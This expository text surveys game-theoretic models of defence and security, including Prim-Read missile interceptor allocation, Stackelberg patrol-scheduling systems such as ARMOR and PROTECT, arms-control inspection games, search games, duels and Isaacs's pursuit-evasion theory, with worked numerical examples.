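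In *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker-Defender Game with Budget Constraints*, the attacker can also spread its effort across several sites. It tends to invest less in the sites the defender values more, because they are harder to attack successfully.

### Prim-Read theory

In missile defence, warheads arrive at a site one after another, and the defender must also decide how many interceptors to fire at each without knowing how many more are coming. R.C. Prim and W.T. Read worked out a solution in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and General Glenn Kent's 1964 study of limiting damage in a nuclear war used it.

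*Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (Karr, 1981) assumes that each interceptor fails with probability q, independently of the others, and that a warhead that gets through destroys its target. In the model, the defender assigns every interceptor in advance to a particular site and a particular place in the order of arrival, such as the third warhead. Neither side can reassign weapons during the attack.

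Start with one site. The defender first picks its "price", p, which is the number of warheads that will destroy it for certain. It then gives each of those p warheads the same chance, 1/p, of being the one that destroys the site. If d(i) is the number of interceptors for the i-th warhead, the first warhead requires

q^d(1) = 1/p.

The second warhead matters only if the first has failed, which has probability (p − 1)/p. Its chance of getting through must therefore be 1/(p − 1), so that the product of the two is again 1/p. Continuing in this way gives

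d(i) = ln(p − i + 1) / ln(1/q).

If interceptors work half the time and the defence is designed so that each of five warheads adds a one-in-five chance of destroying the site, the warheads face 2.32, 2, 1.58, 1 and 0 interceptors in turn, 6.91 in all. The early warheads face more because the site is more likely to still be standing when they arrive. The table compares this deployment with an even spread of the same 6.91 interceptors over the five warheads.

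| Warheads sent | Chance of destruction, Prim-Read | Chance of destruction, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With several sites, the defender equalizes the expected value destroyed per warhead across them. If that value is 2, the attacker needs 5 warheads to destroy a site worth 10 and 2 to destroy a site worth 4. The defender needs 6.91 interceptors at the first site and 1 at the second, so the interceptors, unlike the warheads, are not proportional to the sites' values.

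The calculation does not use the size of the attack. Three warheads destroy an expected value of 6 and seven destroy everything, but no attack destroys an expected value of more than 2 per warhead. The defender can therefore set this limit as low as its stock of interceptors allows, without estimating the enemy's arsenal.

Karr's theorems are narrower than O'Neill's description of Prim-Read deployments as best no matter how many weapons the attacker has. If the defender wants to minimize the largest value destroyed per warhead, the Prim-Read deployment is the single best one for a given stock of interceptors. If the defender wants to minimize the total value destroyed by an attack of a particular size, that deployment is best only if the attack is no larger than needed to destroy the defended sites. Even then, Karr compares it only with deployments that keep defended sites at least as attractive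 to the attacker as undefended ones. For a larger attack that still cannot destroy everything, Karr constructs a deployment that loses less value.

The comparison with bare sites matters because an attacker can target them instead. Suppose the defender knows that exactly five warheads are coming. If the site worth 10 is the only target, the even spread is better, as the last row of the table shows. If there are also several bare sites worth 2 each, the attacker responds to the even spread by sending two warheads at the defended site and three at bare ones, for an expected gain of 12.2. Against the Prim-Read deployment, the attacker's expected gain is 10 however it divides the warheads.

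*Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems* (Burr, Falk and Karr, 1983) assumes that the attacker knows the entire firing schedule, including how many interceptors will meet the third warhead at each site. O'Neill considers this the most questionable assumption in Kent's study. The assumption is cautious, and Karr shows that the attacker can make little use of the information, since a warhead is worth the same at every defended site until enough have arrived to destroy that site. A defender who can keep the schedule secret may do better by randomizing it. Another branch of missile defence theory, used for attacks on missile bases, assumes that the attacker does not know the allocation.

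Burr and colleagues also give a method for turning fractional numbers of interceptors into whole ones. It assigns each warhead in turn the smallest whole number of interceptors that keeps the site's cumulative chance of destruction within the limit. They apply it to US cities, valuing each by its 1980 census population and assuming interceptors that work half the time and a limit of 200,000 people killed per warhead. Their method needs 414 interceptors, compared with 349 for the fractional solution and 446 if every fraction is rounded up. New York, with 2.4 times the population of the next largest city, gets 139 interceptors, while that city gets 43. Cities of 200,000 people or fewer get none.

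Karr argues that it is reasonable to assume missile warheads arrive one at a time, because an attacker who launches everything at once reveals its plan early. Karr finds the assumption much less plausible for aircraft attacking a carrier, since they might all arrive together to saturate the defences. Assigning interceptors in advance is also wasteful, because those reserved for a fifth warhead go unused if only four come.

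### When the defender can respond after the strike

The value of a site may depend on what the defender can do once it is gone. A defender-attacker-defender model adds a third stage, in which the defender runs the damaged system as well as it can:

minimize over defences w [maximize over attacks x (minimize over responses y the cost of y, given w and x)].

The attacker chooses the strike that does the most harm after the defender's best response, and the defender plans its protection with both the strike and the response in mind.

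Suppose a base needs 10 units of fuel a day. Pipeline A carries 6 and pipeline B carries 4. A spare line, C, can replace up to 5 units of the flow through A but cannot replace B. The defender can make one of the three lines indestructible, and after the strike it reroutes what fuel it can. The table shows the largest daily shortage the attacker can cause.

| Line protected | One line attacked | Two lines attacked |
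|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (B) | 4 (B and C) |
| B | 1 (A) | 6 (A and C) |
| C | 4 (B) | 5 (A and B) |

No fixed ranking of the lines gives the right choice against both one attack and two. Against one attack, protecting B leaves a shortage of only 1, because the spare line makes up most of the loss of A. Protecting A, as a ranking by fuel carried would suggest, leaves a shortage of 4. Against two attacks, protecting A is the right choice, because the attacker could otherwise destroy both A and the spare.

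Nicholas and Alderson used this three-stage structure to design a wireless network that carries data, voice and video. The defender plans the network based on how radio signals spread over the terrain, the attacker jams it, and the defender operates what remains. They aim to limit the worst disruption jamming can cause.

The third stage assumes that the operator learns what has failed and can respond before the damage spreads. If switching to line C took a week and the base had fuel for two days, the two-stage ranking would be more accurate. The number of possible attacks also grows quickly. An attacker who can destroy any three of 100 components has 161,700 options, and the modeller must find the best response to each one or prove that it can be ignored.

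### When the attacker does not see what the model assumes

Some attackers respond to defences. Brandt and Sandler found that as governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists turned more towards businesses and private individuals. This finding supports the basic idea of deflection, but it does not show that attackers can compare the exact chances of success at each site.

An attacker may ignore the defences. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, drop the usual assumption that terrorists are always strategic. In the example with sites worth 10 and 4 and a budget of 2, some attackers might always strike the more valuable site, however well defended it is. The equal-attractiveness rule is still best if the chance of facing such an attacker is one-half or less. If the chance is 80 per cent, the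 defender should spend the whole budget on the first site, which lowers the expected loss from 2.33 to 1.88. But if that estimate is wrong and the attacker is strategic, it will attack the undefended second site and the defender will lose 4.

An attacker who sees a defence may still not know how well it works. Bier criticizes earlier models for assuming that attackers know how effective extra spending would be at each site, because even the defender may not know this if nobody has tested the defences. Suppose the money spent on the first site works only half as well as the defender believes. An attack there then succeeds with probability 0.48 instead of 0.23. An attacker who discovers this strikes the first site and causes an expected loss of 4.82, about twice what the defender planned for.

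Some attackers find a target more attractive because it is protected. Computer hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, and terrorists may get more publicity from a successful attack on the Pentagon than from one on an unguarded building. Extra protection can then draw attacks to a site. The rule no longer holds in such cases because the site's value to the attacker rises with the spending on its defence.

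The attacker may also be unable to see the defences in time, as with security at a short event. This matters a great deal if the defender cannot divide its resources finely, and little otherwise. An air marshal, for example, cannot protect half of each of two flights. If there were too few marshals for every flight, attackers who could see which flights had one would choose the others.

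## Randomising patrols and inspections

A scheduler with too few air marshals for every flight can put a marshal on each flight part of the time. Modellers call this problem a Stackelberg security game. The defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then strikes one target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

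If the defender covers target i with probability xᵢ, an attack there gives it an expected payoff of

xᵢRᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Pᵢ,

where Rᵢ is its payoff when a guard is present and Pᵢ its lower payoff when no guard is. The attacker has its own pair of payoffs for each target. The coverage probabilities cannot add up to more than the number of guards.

### What commitment is worth

Suppose there are two targets and one guard. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

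| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at target 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

If the guard always stands at target 1, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets −1. If the guard always stands at target 2, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets −5. If the defender instead covers target 1 with probability p and target 2 the rest of the time, the attacker expects −3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 8p from target 1 and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from target 2. These are equal at p = 0.6, where the defender expects 4 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 0.4 from an attack on target 1 and −0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 from an attack on target 2.

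If the two sides choose simultaneously, the defender still covers target 1 with probability 0.6. The attacker strikes target 1 with probability 0.25, which makes the defender indifferent about which target to cover, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25. With commitment, the guard's schedule stays the same, and the payoff rises to 0.4 only because the attacker always chooses target 1.

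The defender therefore gets 0.4 only if an indifferent attacker strikes the target the defender prefers. The usual justification, which von Stengel (2014) gives for inspectors in *Recursive Inspection Games*, is that the defender can break the tie itself by changing p slightly. At p = 0.59 the attacker strictly prefers target 1 and the defender gets 0.31, which rises to 0.39 at p = 0.599.

The mathematics is sound, but the result requires the defender to control coverage precisely and the attacker to estimate it precisely. If crews cover target 1 for 61 per cent of the time instead of the intended 59, a fully informed attacker switches to target 2 and the defender gets 0.17. An attacker who watched every day for a month would estimate the coverage with a standard error of about nine percentage points, so it could not tell 59 per cent from 61. It would have to watch for about 26 years to distinguish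 59 per cent from 60 with much confidence. A planner can rely on the 0.2 that p = 0.6 guarantees whichever target the attacker picks, and should treat 0.4 as the best case.

### ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT

Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built three systems on this model for American security agencies. Police at Los Angeles International Airport adopted the first, ARMOR, in 2007. It randomizes checkpoints on the airport's six inbound roads, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. It also randomizes the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, said at the launch that ARMOR was meant to keep the same overall coverage as conventional scheduling but make it unpredictable. James Butts, who ran law enforcement at the city's airports, wanted to disrupt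 plots while the attackers were still watching the airport.

According to the slides for *An Interdisciplinary Counter-Terrorism Research Partnership*, the police had to supply the number of possible checkpoint sites, their hours, the traffic flow and its effect on the chance of catching someone, and an estimated priority for each target. ARMOR also allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs, which makes the game harder to solve.

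IRIS schedules federal air marshals on international flights. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues model the air marshal service as committing to a schedule of covered flights before the attacker picks a flight. They derive each flight's value from its attributes because there are too many flights for officials to enter the payoffs one by one.

The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT since April 2011 to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston. PROTECT sets when each patrol starts, which areas it visits and what the crew does in each. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard considered every American port as a test site and chose Boston for its simple, confined geography and its mix of infrastructure.

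An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, describe how their model changed as they worked with the Coast Guard. They first let a patrol travel between almost any two targets, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs and looked like micromanagement of the boat crews. They then grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas and gave crews a choice of activities, with longer ones more likely to catch an attacker. If an activity catches an attacker half the time at a target where the Coast Guard's payoff is 150 for a foiled attack and −50 for a successful one, the Coast Guard's expected payoff from an attack there is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50.

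Contracted risk analysts set the payoffs for Boston from factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths. An and colleagues assumed a zero-sum game for simplicity. ARMOR and IRIS had not required one side's gain to equal the other's loss, since an attacker might, for instance, welcome the publicity from a failed attack. In a zero-sum game, the defender gains nothing by committing to a strategy first if the attacker is perfectly rational.

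### Attackers who make mistakes

PROTECT does not assume a perfectly rational attacker. It uses quantal response, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. The probability that it strikes target i is

qᵢ = exp(λGᵢ) / [exp(λG₁) + … + exp(λG_T)],

where Gᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff at target i given its coverage, T is the number of targets and λ measures how sharply the attacker responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 it picks a target at random, and as λ grows without limit it becomes perfectly rational. An attacker with two options worth 0 and 2 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5 and 95 per cent of the time at λ = 1.5.

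An and colleagues made the change for two main reasons. First, quantal response had predicted people's choices better than rival models in earlier laboratory experiments on security games. Second, a plan built for a perfectly rational attacker is fragile. It tends to leave several targets tied as the defender's worst case, so a lapse in coverage at any of them lowers the result the defender is guaranteed.

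In the two-target example, the abrupt change at p = 0.6 disappears. Against an attacker with λ = 1.5, the defender does best by covering target 1 about 63 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.33. But if the attacker turns out to be perfectly rational, that coverage yields only 0.11.

Nobody had data to estimate λ for terrorists. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker is close to random at λ = 0.5 and close to perfectly rational at λ = 4, and Coast Guard experts advised allowing for a broad range. An and colleagues tested different assumed values against attackers whose λ was drawn evenly from this range, and 1.5 gave the best average result. This value does not automatically transfer to another port, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

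### What the evaluations found

An and colleagues first tested PROTECT in simulations, where its plan did better than one built for a perfectly rational attacker across the whole range of λ they considered plausible. They then let the actual coverage of each target differ from the planned coverage by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, and averaged the results over 200 random samples. With this change, PROTECT's plan did better at every λ they tried, from 0 to 6. These results are good evidence that the plan tolerates a wrong λ and imperfect patrols. They don't show that terrorists choose targets according to quantal response, because the simulations assumed that every attacker did.

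The Coast Guard also released data on its patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT. When people made the schedules, visits peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and on some days crews visited more valuable areas less often than less valuable ones. Under PROTECT, the weekly low disappeared and the more valuable areas received more visits fairly consistently. The size of the improvement is unknown because the Coast Guard blurred the counts for security reasons and merged the patrol areas into fewer, larger ones between the two periods. A simple lottery would also have removed the weekly pattern, but it would not have favoured the valuable areas.

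The Adversarial Perspective Team, a mock attacker team, assessed the port from the viewpoint of someone linked to al-Qaeda. It concluded that deterrence was stronger after PROTECT than before, but An and colleagues report no score. The team was not neutral, since its advice had helped persuade the designers to drop the assumption of perfect rationality. It had also improved the patrol guidance given to boat crews. Crews reported more illicit activity after PROTECT was introduced, with no extra boats, and there were no documented reports from before. The new guidance could explain some or all of that increase.

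The evidence for ARMOR is weaker still. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) say that airport police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms after ARMOR was introduced. Arrests can rise for many reasons, and people carrying drugs are not the attackers in the model. There seems to be no public comparison of schedules for IRIS like the one from Boston, which An and colleagues present as the first of its kind.

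None of the three systems appears to have had a published field trial with a control group. The nearest equivalent is a 2014 experiment by Delle Fave and colleagues on fare inspections on Los Angeles trains. Fare evaders are common enough to count, but terrorist attacks are so rare that a port's record of no attacks before and after PROTECT cannot show whether the patrols deterred anyone. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, it would take centuries of data to show that a system had halved it. The evaluations therefore support the modest claim that the software makes patrols less predictable and matches them better to the stated values of the targets.

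Coast Guard staff suspected a fault when no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., but 60 random draws from 24 hours will miss about two of the hours on average. They also asked why one area kept recurring. It did so because its value was about ten times that of the areas crews rarely visited.

It is unclear whether any of the three systems is still in use. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, a later paper on PROTECT, reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success and was still evaluating the system in New York. The Maritime Executive reports that it was extended to Los Angeles and Long Beach, but neither source shows whether the Coast Guard still uses it. According to HSToday's coverage of a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the air marshal service gives priority to flights it considers higher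 risk, such as those on which a known or suspected terrorist has a ticket. It could do this with or without IRIS.

### Spending a quota of inspections

A treaty inspector also wants to be unpredictable, but may have a fixed number of visits. O'Neill recounts that talks on a nuclear test ban stalled in the early 1960s because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models how to use such a quota. Suspicious events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests, occur one after another. At each event the inspector must decide whether to use an inspection or save it, and the other side can count how many are left.

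The table shows the inspector's payoffs in an example with two events and one inspection. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none.

| | Comply at the first event | Violate at the first event |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the first event | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The −1 at the top left arises because the other side can safely violate at the second event once the inspector has used its inspection. The 0 arises because the inspector is certain to inspect the second event, which deters a violation. If the inspector uses the inspection at the first event with probability p, its expected payoff is −p when the other side complies there and 2p − 1 when it violates. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the inspector's expected loss is 1/3.

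For n events, m inspections and at most one violation, von Stengel's general formula gives an expected loss of

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m events out of n. With ten suspicious events a year, the loss is 0.48 for three inspections and 0.04 for seven, so the dispute over numbers mattered a great deal in this model. With 20 events, the losses are 0.72 and 0.37. The model assumes that both sides know in advance how many events there will be, which is unrealistic for earthquakes.

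An inspector who skips an event does not usually find out whether a violation occurred. Von Stengel shows that the inspector does not need to know this if the penalty for each attempted violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. The best inspection schedule is then the same however many violations the other side plans and however many it has already got away with. This holds even if the gains differ, as when the last of several thefts of nuclear material completes a bomb.

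Michael Maschler pointed out in 1966 that the game is not really zero-sum, because a violation is bad for the inspector even if it is caught. Suppose the inspector loses 1/2 from a caught violation in the two-event game. If both sides choose simultaneously, the other side violates at the first event with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector publicly commits to inspecting the first event with probability 1/3, the other side complies as long as an inspection remains, and the expected loss falls to 1/3.

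This depends on the same tie-breaking assumption as the patrol game, and here the inspector can break the tie by inspecting slightly more often. The inspector also has to be bound by its promise. Once it expects compliance at the first event, it would rather save the inspection, so the other side needs proof that a random device, such as the roulette wheel in von Stengel's example, makes the decision.

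### Screening cargo and travellers

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, recast Dresher's problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. They also solve a version in which the opponent can act every day. In that version, a firm has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days to get rid of them. Each day it can dump one load in the river or dispose of it legally for half the fine for dumping. The inspector can watch the river on only one day, and should choose the first day with probability 1/2.

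Although the firm can dump freely after the inspection, only today's costs affect its choice today, because it faces the same problem tomorrow whatever it does with today's load. An inspection probability of 1/2 makes the expected fine equal to the cost of legal disposal. In Dresher's game with a single violation and 20 events, an inspector with one visit would use it at the first event only one time in 21.

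At a port or an airport, the inspector usually chooses what share of items to check. Suppose a smuggler gains 1 if a container gets through and loses 9 if customs finds the contraband, and a search finds it 80 per cent of the time. If customs opens a share x of containers, the smuggler's expected payoff is (1 − 0.8x) − 9 × 0.8x = 1 − 8x, so opening one container in eight is enough to deter the smuggler. If searches work only 40 per cent of the time, customs has to open one in four.

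The average rate is not enough if the smuggler can choose a route. Suppose customs opens 20 per cent of containers from one port and 5 per cent from another with equal traffic. The average is still one in eight, but a smuggler who uses the second port expects to gain 0.6. The same applies to travellers if an adversary can recruit someone from a group that officers rarely search. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations* proposes using security games to randomise baggage screening. An and colleagues report that the US Transportation Security Administration was evaluating a related system, GUARDS, for airports.

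### When better verification leaves more doubt

Inspections often produce uncertain evidence, and a false accusation can wreck an agreement. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore extends statistical hypothesis testing to inspections where an opponent influences whether the hypothesis is true.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) shows that minimising ambiguity can be the wrong aim for a verification system. Reagan administration officials had called for verification that would leave little ambiguity about Soviet compliance. In the model, one government decides whether to cheat, and a second sees a test result of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse. The second government does not know how much the first would gain from cheating undetected, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table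 compares two tests.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" result if the other side cheats | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Chance of a "guilty" result if it complies | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of cheating | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" result | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" result | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Observer's expected payoff | 0.73 | 0.89 |

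The improved test is better in every respect, yet a "guilty" result now leaves the observer with even odds of guilt. The odds of guilt after a result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely that result is under cheating as under compliance. For a "guilty" result, this ratio is 1.5 with the original test and 7.6 with the improved one. But the improved test deters so much cheating that the odds beforehand fall from 1.14 to 0.13. The odds after a "guilty" result are therefore 1, down from about 1.7 with the original test.

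In equilibrium, the observer accuses after 62 per cent of "guilty" results from the improved test. It would randomize like this only if it were indifferent between accusing and staying silent, and with these payoffs it is indifferent exactly when guilt is as likely as innocence. This is why a "guilty" result leaves an even chance that the government cheated. If the observer always accused, even fewer governments would cheat, and most "guilty" results would be false alarms.

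O'Neill also constructs a case in which a better test increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new test produces far fewer false alarms, and the observer responds by accusing more cautiously. A cheat then faces a slightly lower risk of accusation, yet both sides are better off on average. These examples use invented payoffs and prove only that such effects are possible, but that is enough to show that a government cannot judge a verification system by how certain it feels when the system reports a violation.

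## Searching for, pursuing and intercepting a moving enemy

The targets in patrol and inspection games don't move, so the defender only has to decide which to visit. If the enemy can hide, approach or run away, the model also has to represent distance and time. In a search game, one side looks for another that wants to stay hidden. In a duel, both sides decide when to fire as they get closer to each other. In a pursuit game, each side can usually see the other, and both steer continuously.

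### Hiders and searchers

In the simplest search game, a hider picks one of several areas and a searcher looks in one. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, gives a solution that covers this case. If a look in area i finds a hider there with probability αᵢ, both sides should choose area i with a probability proportional to 1/αᵢ. The searcher then succeeds with probability

1 / (1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + … + 1/αₙ).

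Suppose a submarine hides in one of three areas and a searcher can check only one. If the searcher picks the right area, its sonar finds the submarine 80 per cent of the time in the first area and 40 per cent of the time in each of the other two. Each side should choose the first area one time in five and each of the others two times in five, and the searcher then succeeds 16 per cent of the time. The searcher checks each of the areas where its sonar works less well more often than the first because the submarine is more likely to be there.

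Much applied search theory does not model the hider's choices. Its standard problem comes from Bernard Koopman's work on anti-submarine warfare for the US Navy. The searcher starts with a probability pᵢ that the target is in area i. Searching there with effort φᵢ finds the target, if it is there, with probability 1 − e^(−φᵢ). The best plan divides effort among the areas by the same rule used to divide a defence budget among fixed sites, with pᵢ in place of the site's value.

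For example, a searcher with 2 units of effort thinks a submarine is in area A with probability 0.8 and in area B with probability 0.2. The searcher should put 1.69 units into A and 0.31 into B, which gives a 71 per cent chance of success. If the submarine learns of this plan and goes to B, the chance falls to 26 per cent. An equal split gives 63 per cent wherever the submarine goes, and is the searcher's best plan if the submarine can choose its area.

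Hohzaki says that early work neglected the target's choices because submarines were slow compared with the forces hunting them, so success depended mainly on the search plan. O'Neill found in 1990 that most applied work still assumed a target that does not react, and suggested that two- or three-dimensional space was too hard to include in a game. Assuming that the target does not react is reasonable for a mine, or for a submarine that does not know anyone is looking for it, but less so for modern submarines. Hohzaki says that their greater mobility has made game theory more relevant, and describes a 2011 model in which a submarine receives reports of a carrier group's position and tries to slip through the group's escorts.

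Movement makes these games difficult to solve, even in simple cases. In one game, a "monster" hunts a "princess", and neither knows where the other is until they meet. When both move at speed 1 along a line of length 2, Hohzaki reports only that the value of the game, the expected time until they meet, lies between 15/11 and 13/9.

Speed can also be a choice. In Langford's (1973) *A continuous submarine versus submarine game*, one submarine passes through an area while another patrols back and forth across its course. Going fast shortens the time at risk but makes more noise. Under some conditions, neither going fast nor going slowly is the best strategy. The model assumes that detection is certain within a fixed range and impossible outside it, and it leaves out the possibility that a submarine will hear the one listening for it.

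A submarine that has just attacked a ship has given away its position, but the search area grows rapidly. After two hours at 10 knots, it could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles, an area of about 1,260 square nautical miles. If its battery lasts only an hour at that speed and it must then slow to 3 knots, the area is about 530. *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (2001) adds a finite battery to earlier models that limited only the top speed. It gives upper and lower bounds on the result, not an exact solution.

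### The submarine in the corridor

O'Neill thinks a wartime problem about submarine patrols may have been the first real decision, apart from board games and gambling, that anyone tried to solve as a game, although the solution probably never directed a patrol. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, describe a submarine that must pass through a channel longer than a, the distance it can travel submerged. Each day an aircraft patrols back and forth across the channel at a point x. The aircraft cannot detect a submerged submarine, but if the submarine is on the surface when it passes x, the aircraft finds it with probability P(x), which is lower where the channel is wider.

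If the aircraft always patrols at the narrowest point, the submarine dives there. The aircraft therefore has to vary its position, and it should make the probability of patrolling at x proportional to 1/P(x). The submarine then runs the same risk for every mile it spends on the surface, wherever that is. If the patrols cover a length L, the chance of contact is

H = h(L − a), where 1/h is the integral of 1/P(x) over the length covered.

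The submarine should be submerged at x with probability 1 − H/P(x), which makes the aircraft's chance of contact H at every point it might patrol. The aircraft does not patrol any part of the channel where P(x) is less than H.

In one example, a channel has a narrow stretch of 60 miles, where P is 0.6, and a wide stretch of 40 miles, where P is 0.4. The submarine can travel 40 miles submerged.

| Where the aircraft patrols | Submarine's best reply | Chance of contact |
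|---|---|---|
| Always at the same point | Dive at that point | 0 |
| Evenly along the narrow stretch | Dive for 40 of those 60 miles | 0.20 |
| Evenly along the whole channel | Dive for 40 miles of the narrow stretch | 0.28 |
| Half its days in each stretch, evenly within it | Dive for any 40 miles | 0.30 |

The best patrol visits each mile of the wide stretch one and a half times as often as each mile of the narrow one. In reply, the submarine travels submerged for half of the narrow stretch and a quarter of the wide one, choosing at random where to submerge.

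Morse and Kimball call the problem "much simplified", and it assumes that the submarine does not know where the aircraft is that day. If the submarine could always detect the aircraft in time, it would dive only when it had to, and the chance of contact in this example would fall to zero. German submarines did carry receivers that picked up Allied radar, but the receivers were unreliable. Morse and Kimball report that several Allied squadrons switched off their radar for fear of these receivers before there was any need to, and that Allied aircraft became two or three times less effective as a result.

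### When to fire

Between 1948 and 1952, mathematicians at RAND developed the theory of duels. A pressing question at the time was when a fighter and an atomic bomber should open fire on each other. In the basic duel, two sides approach with one shot each, and the first to hit wins. Each side's accuracy rises from 0 at long range to 1 at point-blank range. A side that fires early will probably miss, but if it waits, the other may hit it first.

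In a noisy duel, each side hears the other's shot. A side that fires and misses loses, because the other can hold its fire until it is certain to hit. If both have accuracy a, the side that fires first wins with probability a and the other wins with probability 1 − a. Firing first is better only when a is above 1/2, so both sides wait until accuracy reaches 1/2 and then fire.

If the sides are not equally accurate, they should fire when their two hit probabilities add up to 1, a condition that *A Versatile Stochastic Duel Game* (2019) also uses. For example, if side B's accuracy is always the square root of side A's, both should fire when A's accuracy is 0.38 and B's is 0.62. If A wrongly believes the two are equally accurate, it will wait until its own accuracy is 0.5. B can then fire just before that, with accuracy 0.71, which cuts A's chance of winning from 38 to 29 per cent.

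In a silent duel, neither side knows whether the other has fired. If one side always fired at accuracy 1/2, an enemy who knew this could fire a moment earlier and win half the time. The predictable side would win a quarter of the time, and both would miss in the remaining quarter. Both sides therefore have to randomize when they fire.

Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, state the solution in terms of the chance of missing. In terms of accuracy a, each side fires with probability density

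1/(4a³) for a between 1/3 and 1.

In equilibrium, neither side fires before accuracy reaches 1/3. An enemy following this strategy hits with probability 1/2 if it is not hit first. A side that fires at accuracy a, before the enemy's earliest firing time, therefore wins with probability a and loses with probability (1 − a)/2, and these are equal at a = 1/3. Each side fires before accuracy reaches 1/2 with probability 5/8. Firing early is less dangerous when shots are silent, because the enemy does not learn of a miss and so does not know that it can safely wait for a certain hit.

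These results also depend on the value of a draw. In the silent duel above, a double miss counts as half a win for each side. If it counts as a loss for both, Alpern and Howard's formula gives 0.41 instead of 1/3 as the lowest accuracy at which a duellist should fire. With three equally skilled marksmen who share the prize if all miss, this threshold is 1/4.

### Isaacs and the barrier

Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of pursuit games at RAND in the early 1950s, but few people noticed it until his book appeared in 1965. Pursuit games are differential games, in which the players continuously steer a moving system. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) describes the parts of such a game.

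The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation, such as both players' positions. The controls, u and v, are what the two players choose at each moment, such as their headings. The state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, u, v).

The payoff usually combines a value for the final state with a cost that builds up along the way:

K(final state) + integral of L(x, u, v) over time.

In a chase, the payoff is often the time until capture, which the pursuer wants to minimize and the evader wants to maximize. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's control for every state, so each player can respond to what the other has done.

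Isaacs separated the question of who wins, the "game of kind", from the question of by how much, the "game of degree". Some starting states allow the pursuer to force a capture, and others allow the evader to escape whatever the pursuer does. The surface between the two sets is the barrier. If ν is the direction perpendicular to it, then at each point of a smooth barrier

min over u of [max over v of ν · f(x, u, v)] = 0.

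On the barrier, each player can stop the other from pushing the state across to the side where the other wins.

For the game of degree, let V(x) be the payoff if both play optimally from state x. When the rules do not change with time, V satisfies Isaacs's equation:

min over u of [max over v of (L + ∇V · f)] = 0.

If a player makes a mistake, the other can secure a better result than V promised at the start.

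The theory assumes that both players know the state exactly and without delay, but not the control the other is about to use. Bernhard says that no practical method exists for problems with more than three or four state variables, except when the equations are linear and the costs quadratic. The problem of two aircraft manoeuvring in three dimensions exceeds that limit.

### Guarding a target against an equally fast attacker

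*Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021) credits Isaacs with a geometric method for games in which a defender guards an area against an attacker of the same speed. For example, suppose the target is at (0, 0), the attacker at (6, 0) and the defender at (0, 4), in kilometres. Both players move at 1 kilometre a minute and can turn instantly. The defender stops the attacker by reaching it. The attacker tries to get as close to the target as possible before that happens, and the defender tries to keep the attacker as far from the target as possible.

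The solution depends on which points each player can reach first. The boundary is the line of points equally far from both:

(x − 6)² + y² = x² + (y − 4)², which simplifies to 3x − 2y = 5.

The target is on the defender's side of this line. The point on the line closest to the target is (15/13, −10/13), at a distance of 5/√13, or about 1.39 kilometres.

The attacker can always get that close by running straight to this point, because it is nearer than the defender to every point on the way, so the defender cannot catch it earlier. The defender can prevent it from getting any closer by mirroring the attacker's moves across the line. The two then stay equally far from the line, and if the attacker reaches it they meet there. The value of the game is therefore 1.39 kilometres. If both play well, they run straight to the same point and meet after about 4.9 minutes.

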